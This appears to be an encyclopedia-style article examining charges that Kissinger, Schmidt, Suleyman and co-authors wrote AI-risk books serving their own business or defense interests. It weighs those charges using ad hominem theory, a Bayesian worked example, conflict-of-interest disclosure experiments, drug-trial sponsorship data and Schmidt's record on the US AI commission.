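# Self-interest charges against AI risk books by technology executives

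## The books, their authors and the accusations

Since 2021, technology executives who build, finance or sell artificial intelligence have published popular books warning that it is dangerous. The best known are *The Age of AI* (2021), *The Coming Wave* (2023) and *Genesis* (2024). The former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt wrote *The Age of AI* with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, and *Genesis* with the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote *The Coming Wave* with the writer Michael Bhaskar. Critics say the warnings serve the authors' companies, investments or defense ties. Defenders reply that people who have run AI companies know things about AI that outsiders don't.

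The dispute begins with a conflict of interest, which exists when someone's private stake could bias a judgment that other people rely on, whether or not it does. It is therefore fairly easy to show that these authors have conflicts of interest, but much harder to show that the conflicts shaped what they wrote.

### What the authors warn of and ask for

In *The Age of AI*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher worry mostly about human reason, because machine-learning systems reach results that nobody can fully explain and people may defer to them anyway. Nye (2021), a political scientist who admired the book, took its warning to be that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason. The book asks for guidelines on how AI should act, and MIT News quotes the authors as saying that now is the time to set them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (2021), for Issues in Science and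 Technology, Marc Rotenberg found more specific requests in the book: licensing to check that a system is proficient, no protection for AI speech in democratic debate, and perhaps some restrictions on AI itself. The authors oppose a halt because they think it would only hand the future to braver people. Schmidt asked for more when he discussed the book at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works against weapons of mass destruction. According to the group's Patricia Jaworek, he wanted humans to keep the final decision over weapons, and a "no-surprise" treaty under which countries would not run tests in secret.

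Suleyman fears the spread of powerful technology. Almost every basic invention has become cheaper and easier to use until it was everywhere, and in *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar expect the same of AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. They foresee AI-driven cyberattacks, automated wars and engineered pandemics, each perhaps unlikely but terrible if it happened. Preventing them could also be terrible if frightened governments began watching everyone all the time. To avoid both outcomes, they propose containment, which they define as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially even close down a technology. Somebody must have the legal and political power to do this as well as the technical means. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an excerpt from the book, adds that regulation is necessary but will not be enough, because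 it stops neither accidents nor determined bad actors.

Suleyman's book closes with ten steps toward containment, which Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs describe in *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review in Issues in Science and Technology. Suleyman wants an "Apollo program" for safety research, audits to check that safety measures work, and slower development, perhaps through export controls. He wants critics of AI to start building it, and companies to pursue a purpose alongside profit. He wants governments to build technology themselves, set standards and negotiate treaties. He also calls for a safety culture among researchers and a public movement. The tenth step is to make the other nine fit together. *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 review of the book in Publishers Weekly, also mentions a reliable off switch for every AI and government licences for the most sophisticated systems.

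*Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024) covers politics, security, prosperity and science, and then strategy. According to the summary in Publishers Weekly's *Genesis* (2024), countries might attack each other's infrastructure with AI-powered computer viruses, and people who cannot follow a machine's reasoning might return to accepting authority without explanation, as their premodern ancestors did. The authors also hope for cheap substitutes for oil and gas, and for longer lives. They mainly ask that people develop AI in keeping with humanity's moral convictions. Publishers Weekly called this "a vague cop-out", while the New York Journal of Books reviewer of *Genesis* thought the same request, to align AI with human values, was the book's key insight.

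### What the authors did for a living, and what readers could learn of it

Kissinger was 98 when *The Age of AI* appeared in November 2021, and still in demand as an adviser to presidents and other world leaders, according to the author note on Hachette Book Group's page for his last book, *Genesis*. Schmidt had left Google but still owned about 1 percent of its stock, as The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* pointed out. He had just finished chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the Pentagon, and had founded a nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to continue its work.

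Huttenlocher, who looks like the academic of the group, sat on the boards of Amazon, which sells AI services and the computing power behind them, and of the glassmaker Corning. He was also dean of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's new college of computing and chaired the MacArthur Foundation, a large charity. GeekWire reported his arrival at Amazon in 2016, and MIT mentioned both board seats when it announced him as dean. Hachette Book Group also mentioned them in its author note for *The Age of AI*, so readers who looked at the note could find out about his commercial interest in AI.

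When *The Coming Wave* came out in September 2023, Suleyman was chief executive of Inflection AI, a start-up he had co-founded the year before. An author note from that period, preserved on the bookselling site uculture.fr, gives his title but not the company's value or his wealth. *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future*, a review by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, put Inflection's value at $4 billion and Suleyman's fortune at roughly half a billion. Suleyman was open about his work, however. He recounts founding DeepMind in the first chapter, and in the excerpt he speaks "as a builder of these technologies". The 2025 paperback lists his next job, chief executive of Microsoft AI.

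Bhaskar's ties are harder to see. The paperback describes him as a writer and publisher based in the UK. IE University's catalogue entry also lists him as a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind from 2017 to 2019, while Suleyman was there. MIX Conference's speaker biography, *Michael Bhaskar*, describes him as working on strategy and communications at Microsoft AI. Bhaskar has thus worked for two companies that Suleyman helped to found or run.

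*Genesis* appeared in November 2024, a year after Kissinger died. Mundie spent 22 years at Microsoft, where he served as chief research and strategy officer, and retired in 2014. His work there included dealing with governments on technology policy, according to the Institute for Systems Biology's *Craig Mundie*. By 2024 he ran a consultancy, Mundie & Associates. According to the author notes on Hachette Book Group's page for the book, he advises Microsoft on quantum computing and cybersecurity and invests in or advises young AI companies, whose names are not given.

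The publisher's author notes leave out OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Three weeks after publication, *Book Launch* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, billed Mundie as an OpenAI adviser. COSM's *Craig Mundie*, a conference biography, also lists OpenAI among his clients. Schmidt's note covers his career at Google and his nonprofits but none of his AI investments. A jacket biography is not a financial filing, and Mundie plainly wasn't keeping his OpenAI role secret. But readers who saw praise from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the publisher's page could not learn there that Mundie advised Altman's company.

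### Four accusations

Critics often run several accusations together, and evidence for one may do nothing for another.

An author may be seeking rules that protect his own firm. Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to govern. An incumbent, meaning a company already established in a market, may want regulators to stay weak, or it may want demanding rules, such as an expensive licence, that it can afford and a newcomer can't. Business people call anything that keeps new competitors out a moat.

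Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the weak-regulation version of the self-interest charge against *The Age of AI* in The American Prospect (2021). They argued that Schmidt and his co-authors present Big Tech's computing power as critical national infrastructure, and the companies as too important to regulate or break up. This came just as critics of those companies were gaining influence in the Biden administration. Whittaker and Suchman summarize the book's message as "Regulation is dangerous", which seems too strong given the licensing idea and the restrictions that Rotenberg found in the same book. But Rotenberg adds that Schmidt had earlier criticized the European Union's AI bill, especially its attempt to make AI transparent.

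The accusation that executives want regulation in order to keep out competitors would fit Suleyman better, since he proposes licences. But Publishers Weekly reported that proposal without objection, and the Center for Genetics and Society complained only in general terms about rich technologists who want to make the decisions as well as the profit.

Critics also charge that warnings of powerful and dangerous AI exaggerate what the product can do and so help to sell it. The Nation made this charge in December 2021, quoting the software engineer Dwayne Monroe's description of Schmidt as "a hype man for a super charged ad firm". The magazine complained that the book makes much of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, although its answers were often silly, wrong or racist and public demonstrations rarely included those answers. Whittaker and Suchman found that most of the book's examples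 came from Google or companies it had bought. The book mentions Microsoft for Tay, a chatbot that turned racist, and Facebook for faulty content moderation. The American Prospect piece calls this "product placement".

The tally is good evidence that the book favours Google examples, but weaker evidence that it was written to promote Google. DeepMind, which Google owned, had produced many of the most striking AI results of those years. Other prominent examples in the book, such as GPT-3, had nothing to do with Google. Publishers Weekly's review *The Age of A.I.* (2021) complained that another of these, halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with AI, comes up "time and time again". The hype charge also fails if the danger is as large as the authors claim, whereas the capture charge could still hold, because a firm could profit from a licence rule even if every warning were true.

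Third, Whittaker and Suchman accuse Schmidt of inflating the threat from China to win public money for the technology industry, much of it through defense. They treat *The Age of AI* as a companion to the NSCAI's March 2021 report, which called for $40 billion of federal investment in AI and warned that China might otherwise surpass the United States. They also look at the SCSP, which Schmidt says he modeled on a 1950s project that Nelson Rockefeller funded and Kissinger led. Kissinger used that project to argue for a vast increase in military spending.

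The parallel is telling, but it applies more to Schmidt's commission and his nonprofit than to the book. Whittaker and Suchman quote the authors at length on how inevitable AI is, but never on China. A better link between the book and China is Schmidt's essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in which he started from the book's account of large online platforms and argued that the United States must strengthen its innovation economy to stay ahead of China.

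The last accusation is hypocrisy, that the author does not do what he tells others to do. The Center for Genetics and Society accuses Suleyman of this, citing the fact that DeepMind put him on leave over his treatment of staff. It also cites an ethics council he worked on at Google, which the company scrapped after nine days. More than 2,500 employees had objected to one member's remarks about gay and transgender people. Suleyman disagreed with the member's opinions but argued that the council should hear the full range of views because Google is a global company. The reviewer's verdict was "Profit over principle". If that is fair, it is a reason to doubt Suleyman as a guide to governing AI, but it does not affect whether engineered pandemics are a real risk.

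### How reviewers judged the authors' position

Publishers Weekly wrote that Suleyman's account of the achievements of DeepMind, his old company, "can come across as self-serving". The remark is about that account, not his motive for warning people, and the magazine also called the book shrewd and sober in the same short review.

One of the ten steps is that credible critics must become practitioners. Mitcham and Fuchs note that Suleyman presents himself as a model for this, recalling how he put ethics and safety beside profit when he founded DeepMind. The advice is convenient for him, because if the best critics are those who build AI, then starting an AI company becomes a way of making AI safer, and people who only write about oversight matter less. But Mitcham and Fuchs do not accuse him of bad faith. They call his effort sincere and liken him to the nuclear scientists who founded the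 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 out of fear of the weapons they had made. They do find many of his proposals naive, and they wonder whether he has fallen into the wishful thinking he warns others about.

The Center for Genetics and Society objected most to what Suleyman left out. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs at Google after warning that its technology could reproduce social biases. Suleyman's book mentions neither Gebru nor the scholar Ruha Benjamin, and it gives little space to bias in AI. Reviewers of *The Age of AI* made similar objections. Rotenberg wrote that the book dismisses the problem by observing that bias is found throughout society, and Whittaker and Suchman found no discussion of the climate costs of large AI systems or the use of AI to control workers at Uber and Amazon.

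This may be the most useful observation in the critical reviews, because it suggests where to look for the effect of an author's self-interest. An executive can warn about a future catastrophe without admitting a fault in anything his company sells today. Suleyman only partly fits this pattern. In his first chapter he recalls telling a room of technology founders and chief executives that AI could invade privacy, spread misinformation and put large numbers of people out of work. He also recalls warning them that the public would come for "the makers of technology" with pitchforks, and says they were unmoved.

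Other readers saw Suleyman's career as the reason to listen to him. The book's website, The Coming Wave, carries a starred notice from Kirkus Reviews, which found clarity and authority in a "voice that cannot be ignored". It also carries praise from the security expert Bruce Schneier for "the ultimate insider" and from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who thought it more important than ever that someone inside the industry should write so honestly. Winter (2024), a law-firm librarian, called the book knowledgeable and recommended it in a review also titled *The Coming Wave*. Even the hostile Center for Genetics and Society agreed that the book was valuable for its insider's view of the containment problem, and recommended reading it on the principle of "know your enemy".

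Some of the praise comes from people with interests of their own. Schmidt endorsed *The Coming Wave*, and Suleyman endorsed *Genesis*. Reid Hoffman, who called Suleyman's book the best analysis yet of what AI means for humanity, had co-founded Inflection with him. The historian Niall Ferguson called *The Coming Wave* brilliant in Bloomberg and later wrote the foreword to *Genesis*. The publisher advertises that *The Economist* chose *The Coming Wave* as a book of the year, and according to the book's website Suleyman sits on *The Economist*'s board. The endorsements are therefore poor evidence that disinterested experts shared the authors' view, though none of this shows that anybody praised a book they disliked.

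The Schmidt books had a cooler reception, mostly for reasons other than self-interest. Publishers Weekly found little to recommend in *The Age of AI* despite "the authors' bona fides". It complained that the authors speculate a great deal in *Genesis* and neglect the known limits of AI. Library Journal's review of *Genesis* found no persuasive support for their picture of AI as an unstoppable force. Both criticisms would support a charge of hype, though neither reviewer made that charge. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *Genesis*, called Schmidt and Mundie recognized AI experts, and Coleman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, treated the mixture of diplomat, entrepreneur and strategist as a strength.

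On LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, *Book review: Genesis* (2024) recommended the book to readers who respect Kissinger's forecasts much more than those of people with connections to technology companies. The recommendation oddly treats Kissinger as independent of such companies, although he wrote both of his AI books with men who had connections to them. *The Nation* had already suggested that in the first book his gloom mostly gave way to his co-authors' enthusiasm.

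## How much an author's interest should count against a warning

A warning can be true even if the executive who gives it profits from it. Rejecting a claim just because it suits the person making it is a fallacy called the circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies find that their factories pollute no more than the law allows. Those studies may still be sound. But an author's interest can make a claim weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on what the reader has to take on trust.

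### Arguments and testimony

According to Palomar College's *Ad Hominem*, a speaker's conflict of interest is a distraction when we are deciding whether to accept an argument, because we can judge the argument for ourselves. This applies to much of these books. Suleyman's claim that inventions get cheaper and spread rests on history, so a historian can test it without knowing what Inflection was worth. Mitcham and Fuchs wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that professional historians would find his picture of technological waves simplistic, a criticism that doesn't depend on his finances.

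Other passages are the author's own testimony. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar write that Suleyman had been making the book's case in private for a decade. Most readers cannot check this, so it matters whether he has a reason to tell the story that way.

The philosophers Krabbe and Walton (1993) discuss a similar case in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*. Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated and that fixing the problem would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob has made a reasonable point, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about the job. He has shifted a burden onto her, which she can meet by showing, for instance, that an independent agency reached the same conclusion. Executives who warn about AI can likewise point to independent people who give the same warnings. Bob would go too far if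 he said that nothing a coal director says could ever count, which Krabbe and Walton call "poisoning the well".

Philosophers disagree about whether such attacks are fallacies. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* rejects the category, while Scientific American reports Walton's later view that personal attacks are usually fallacious but legitimate when they bear on the point at issue. On either view, a reader may ask how far to trust Schmidt about something only he has seen. Yap warns in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognize that it is irrelevant.

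### What insiders know and what they will say

The case for listening to insiders is that they have seen things other people haven't. Suleyman says he has watched AI up close for a decade and a half and is convinced it will bring the most important transformation of our lifetimes. Schmidt writes in his endorsement of the book that nobody has been closer to AI than Suleyman or is better placed to outline its risks.

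This argument is strong on some subjects, such as what unreleased models can do, how quickly costs are falling, and how companies treat warnings from their own staff. It is much weaker on engineered pandemics. Suleyman's account of that danger begins at a university seminar, where a professor with more than two decades of experience described how cheap DNA printers had become and concluded that one person is probably now able to kill a billion people. Suleyman was shaken, but he was listening in the audience, so on this subject he is passing on someone else's expertise.

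Suleyman's advice that "credible critics must become practitioners" takes the insider argument further. He complains that critics put too much faith in "writing theoretical oversight frameworks or op-eds calling for regulation". He may well be right that people who build AI understand it better and have more influence over it. But if only practitioners were credible, every credible critic would have a salary, shares or colleagues to protect. An outside auditor with good access can also learn a great deal about a system without owning any of the company, and audits are among his own ten steps.

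The psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken named two biases that can make a speaker's account inaccurate. A speaker with a "knowledge bias" is sincere but has a distorted view, perhaps because of his background. A speaker with a "reporting bias" knows the facts well enough but is unwilling to state them accurately. Experience inside a company may give someone better knowledge but also more reasons to keep quiet or exaggerate.

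"I am biased when it comes to the question of whether this matters," Suleyman writes, because working in AI has taught him to see the world through technology. He doesn't say that money might affect what he reports. He mentions being "a founder of two AI companies" to explain why readers might have expected a more utopian book from him. In effect, he offers his business interests as a reason to believe the warning, which is fair only if the warning ran against those interests.

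### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how much a warning should change a reader's mind. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that this speaker would give the warning if the danger is serious, divided by the probability that he would give it if the danger is not serious.

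Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious, which makes the odds 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that an executive with something to gain would give a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger is serious and 0.6 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the warning raises the odds to 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27%. The table compares the executive with two other speakers. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real author.

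| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has something to gain | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Is disinterested | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 64% |
| Warns at his own cost | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 83% |

The speaker who stands to lose if people believe his warning is the least likely of the three to speak up about a real danger. But his warning is the most convincing, because he would hardly ever give it falsely. This is why people value such statements, known as testimony against interest.

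For the executive with something to gain, most of the dispute is about the 0.6, the probability that he would warn even if there were no danger. If critics could show that self-interest raises it to 0.9, the same as if the danger were real, the ratio would be 1, so the warning would be worthless as evidence and the reader should stay at 20%. If his defenders could show that it is only 0.3, the reader should go up to 43%. The warning would be evidence that AI is safe, and the reader should go below 20%, only if the executive were *more* likely to warn when there is no danger, which is hard to believe of anyone.

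The same calculation can account for the defenders' point about knowledge. An honest outsider who understands little about AI might warn with probability 0.5 if the danger is serious and 0.4 if it isn't. This warning would raise the reader's probability of serious danger to only 24%, slightly less than the conflicted executive's warning would.

The same reasoning applies to silence. When the speaker who would be hurt by giving a warning says nothing, the reader's belief in the danger falls only from 20% to 13%, because such a person often stays silent about real dangers. An executive's silence about the faults of products his company already sells is therefore not very reassuring.

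### Interests that point both ways

The example so far assumes that we know which claim would serve the speaker's interest, but we may not. Krabbe and Walton discuss Wilma, a coal company director. Critics can call her biased if she says acid rain is a minor problem, and they can ask why she works for a coal company if she says it is a serious one. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma and conclude that critics must leave Wilma some way to reply.

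AI executives are in much the same position. Suleyman wrote that AI was dangerous, and critics can say that he was advertising its power or asking for rules that suited him, but if he had written that it was safe, they could have accused him of protecting Inflection from regulators. Both accusations are plausible because a warning can help a company by attracting investors, recruits and invitations from ministers, or hurt it by bringing lawsuits, restrictions and public anger.

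The charge of self-interest is easier to assess one statement at a time. An AI company's investors like to hear that "AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful", but not that "our current product harms people". A call for governments to be able to close down a technology seems to go against the interests of the person selling it, but he risks little if nobody expects them to do it. How much a licensing proposal counts as evidence depends on whether the author had a stake in a large company or a small one when he made it.

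If Suleyman's account is accurate, his "pitchforks" talk to technology founders is better evidence of sincerity than his book, because he was telling powerful people in his own industry something they didn't want to hear. The talk also came years before the book. By 2023, he writes, once-niche fears about technology had "exploded into the mainstream".

### How listeners treat speakers who defy expectations

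Eagly, Wood and Chaiken tested how listeners respond to such speakers in an experiment published in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the design. Participants read about a town whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of protecting the river. Some participants learned that the lawyer had worked for either industrial or environmental interests. Some learned that the audience was either company workers, or environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

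Participants thought a candidate with an environmental background was sincere but suspected that his background had biased his view, and he was less persuasive than a candidate from industry who took the same position. A candidate who told a friendly audience what it wanted to hear seemed insincere and was also less persuasive. Participants were reasoning roughly as Bayes' rule recommends, giving more weight to a statement that the speaker's background and audience couldn't explain.

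Other experiments broadly agree, but not all do. Wood cites a 1968 experiment in which a speaker who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about. All these studies measure persuasion, and a speaker can persuade people without deserving to. An executive who reminds readers that they would expect optimism from him may get the benefit of testimony against interest even if the warning does him no harm.

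### Why disclosure is not a cure

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing an interest can make advice worse, although disclosure seems the natural remedy because readers who know about an interest can allow for it. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title, the researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. The estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and guessed what the coins were worth. The advisers examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

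Estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar, which averaged $18.16, and earned more for accurate guesses in all three conditions. In one condition, their advisers also earned more when the guesses were accurate, and the estimators knew this. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, but the researchers told estimators this in only one.

| Average result | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
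|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may inflate their advice to compensate for the discounting they expect, and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more on average, but the advice had risen by $4. The increase in their errors was statistically significant, while the fall in their earnings just missed the usual threshold.

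One flaw in the experiment was that students tended to undervalue the coins even when they had no reason to, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess toward the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, although individual guesses varied widely. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses near the campus. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict copied the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those who disclosed their conflict $255,394.

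Later laboratory work is divided. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduce the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Cain helped to make the original finding, so he has an interest here too, but readers can check this argument. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

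A famous author is probably closer to Deck and Tracy's advisers than to an anonymous student, and his pay doesn't depend on how frightened each reader becomes. The coin-jar results therefore give little reason to think that being open about his companies led Suleyman to exaggerate. They do give readers a reason to stay on guard after an author discloses an interest.

Readers are also bad at making the correction. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggestion that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answers up or down. The suggestions still strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Any correction people do make may also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951) studied the "sleeper effect", in which people at first discount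 a message because they suspect the speaker's motives, then later remember the message but forget who gave it.

### What drug trials add

Medicine offers a better measure of how much interests distort serious work by experts, which laboratory games can't show. Drug trials usually name their sponsors, so researchers can compare thousands of them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that made such comparisons. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

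Cochrane found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). It rated the evidence moderate for the first finding and low for the second. Sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method and did better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks do not explain.

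Some of the gap may arise without bias, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. In a more recent analysis, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favored the sponsor in 92.1% of trials that industry funded alone and in about 80% of those it funded jointly with others.

These figures compare sponsored studies with other studies, not true findings with false ones, so they are not likelihood ratios. They do suggest that a competent author with a stake may report accurate facts and use respectable methods, while the emphasis and conclusions lean toward the sponsor. The lean in Cochrane's figures is fairly modest, and doctors who ignored every sponsored trial would throw away a lot of good evidence. An executive's book could easily lean further, since it has no control group, protocol or blinding.

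### Five questions for each case

Nobody can compare thousands of executives' books in this way, so the evidence has to come from what each author owned, proposed and did. Five questions help to sort that evidence.

1. Did the interest exist when he wrote? An investment he made two years later is weak evidence about his motives at the time, unless he was already planning it.
2. Would his advice benefit it? Owning AI shares is not enough. There should be a plausible route from a particular proposal to a particular stake, and any proposal that would hurt the same stake counts on the other side.
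3. Did he disclose it, and to whom? Confidential disclosures to a government body, such as Schmidt made as chairman of the NSCAI, do nothing for the public. Disclosure lets readers make an allowance, but they still have to make it.
4. Did he act at a cost to himself? Giving up sales, shares, a post or a product launch is much harder to explain as self-serving than writing a chapter about responsibility.
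5. Did his later conduct fit the advice? If it didn't, he may have been insincere, or he may have changed his mind or found the advice too hard to follow.

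## Eric Schmidt's AI investments while he chaired the US commission on AI

For five years before *The Age of AI* came out, Eric Schmidt advised the US government on technology while owning stakes in technology companies. Readers can therefore check the charge of self-interest against official records as well as his book.

### From the Pentagon to the commission

In 2016 Defense Secretary Ash Carter persuaded Schmidt, who was still executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, to become the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on new technology. Schmidt refused at first because he had no military expertise, according to *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022), a profile in the magazine The Wire China. He later visited more than 100 bases and was troubled to find that staff at one in Qatar scheduled refueling flights on whiteboards.

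Complaints about his interests began on that board. Roma Laster, the official who monitored its conflicts of interest, objected after Schmidt reportedly asked which cloud company a Pentagon project used and, when told it was Amazon, whether the project's managers had considered another. Google also sells cloud services, but a question at a briefing is weak evidence of favoritism. In 2017 Google won a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Schmidt has said he had no part in the choice, and Northrop found no evidence that Google got preferential treatment because of him.

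Congress created the NSCAI in 2018, and Mac Thornberry, a Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Schmidt to it. Schmidt also remained chairman of the Defense Innovation Board until 2020, according to the Tech Transparency Project, a technology watchdog group. In 2019 he was advising both the Pentagon and Alphabet. At a commission conference that year, he introduced the general in charge of the Pentagon's AI center and a senior Google executive, and said he was probably the only person alive who worked with and for both. The audience laughed, and he added that he wanted to disclose his conflict of interest.

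The commission published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. About a dozen of its staff moved to the new SCSP, including the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. Thornberry joined SCSP's board of advisers, as did Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who had been the commission's vice chairman. *The Age of AI* came out that November, so Schmidt must have done most of his work on it while he was chairman.

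### What the commission asked for

The commissioners wanted $40 billion a year for AI research, including $8 billion from the Pentagon. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called this "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending over the following years. They also suggested perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking. Their main reason was China. Congress had not mentioned China when it set up the commission, but Northrop counts more than 600 mentions in the final report.

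In *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, Schmidt (2021) told senators in his own name, a week before the report appeared, that the threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies was "a national crisis". He said companies already sold much of the new technology the military needed, and advised the Pentagon to "buy more of it". Of his recommendations, this came closest to sending money to companies like the ones he had invested in.

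Schmidt also told the senators he was worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to make the largest AI breakthroughs, and he wanted the government to subsidize computing power for other researchers. The proposal may have been a good one, but it isn't testimony against his own interest, even though it might seem to help Google's future rivals at Google's expense. He proposed to build the service on "a federation of cloud platforms", in partnership with business, so the companies that rent out computing power could expect to be paid for it. Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, both sat on the commission.

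Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told Congress that the commission had drafted legislation and executive orders along with its recommendations, to help Congress move quickly. Schmidt explained why at a Washington event two years later, recorded in FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023). A friend who had written a doctorate on government commissions had told him that most of them fail because people admire the report and then do nothing. So his staff wrote laws "on behalf of the Congress". Schmidt admitted that this was "pretty arrogant", and said that about two-thirds of the text was now part of the annual defense authorization act.

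Other counts measure different things but also suggest a lot of influence. Northrop reports that by June 2022 presidents had signed 54 pieces of legislation that the commission wrote. A former commission spokesperson told the AI newsletter The Batch, for its article *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, that lawmakers put 19 recommendations into the 2021 defense act alone. Schmidt also described commission staff who took government jobs as "emissaries", and compared this to a business rule that a company is likely to buy from you if you can put your own person inside it. He was talking about selling ideas, but the comparison is damaging to him given the criticism of his investments.

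His claims about money are harder to accept. Warren (2022), a Democratic senator who wrote to the Pentagon about his investments, quotes his claim that the commission helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion". Yet funding for civilian AI research at first fell far short of the commission's target of $32 billion a year by 2026. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), notes that the Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for such research in 2022. By the time he made this claim, Schmidt was paying for the SCSP, so he had some reason to make the commission sound powerful.

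### What Schmidt owned

Schmidt's largest technology holding, his Alphabet stock, was publicly known. In June 2022 he still had about $5.3 billion of it, roughly a quarter of his estimated fortune. Defense contracts have little effect on the value of a stake that size, but antitrust law could have a large effect. In an interview with Axios that year, he said that antitrust was "a domestic issue" and that the real issue was to compete against China and win. He has also cited China in arguing against AI regulation. The Alphabet stake is stronger evidence of a link between his warnings about China and his wealth than any Pentagon contract, although he gave the interview after the commission had closed.

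The smaller holdings were more closely related to the commission's work. CNBC and the technology news site Protocol reported on them in October 2022, and Warren summarized their findings in a December 13 letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The most important was Rebellion Defense, which began writing AI software for the military in the summer of 2019, when Schmidt chaired both the commission and the Defense Innovation Board. It quickly raised $63 million with Schmidt on its board, according to The American Prospect. Two of its employees later joined the teams that reviewed government agencies for Joe Biden before he took office.

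Protocol found that the Air Force had selected Rebellion to receive up to $950 million in contracts for a system that gathers and analyzes battlefield data. The $950 million is a maximum, and the Air Force contract Northrop describes was worth $1.5 million. Even a small contract can be valuable to a young defense company, because its investors are betting on what the Pentagon will buy later.

Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had also funded Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's advanced research agency while he chaired the commission. He had personally invested in Beacon, a freight company that uses AI in its logistics software. Beacon has a much weaker connection to the commission's advice because its customers are companies that ship goods.

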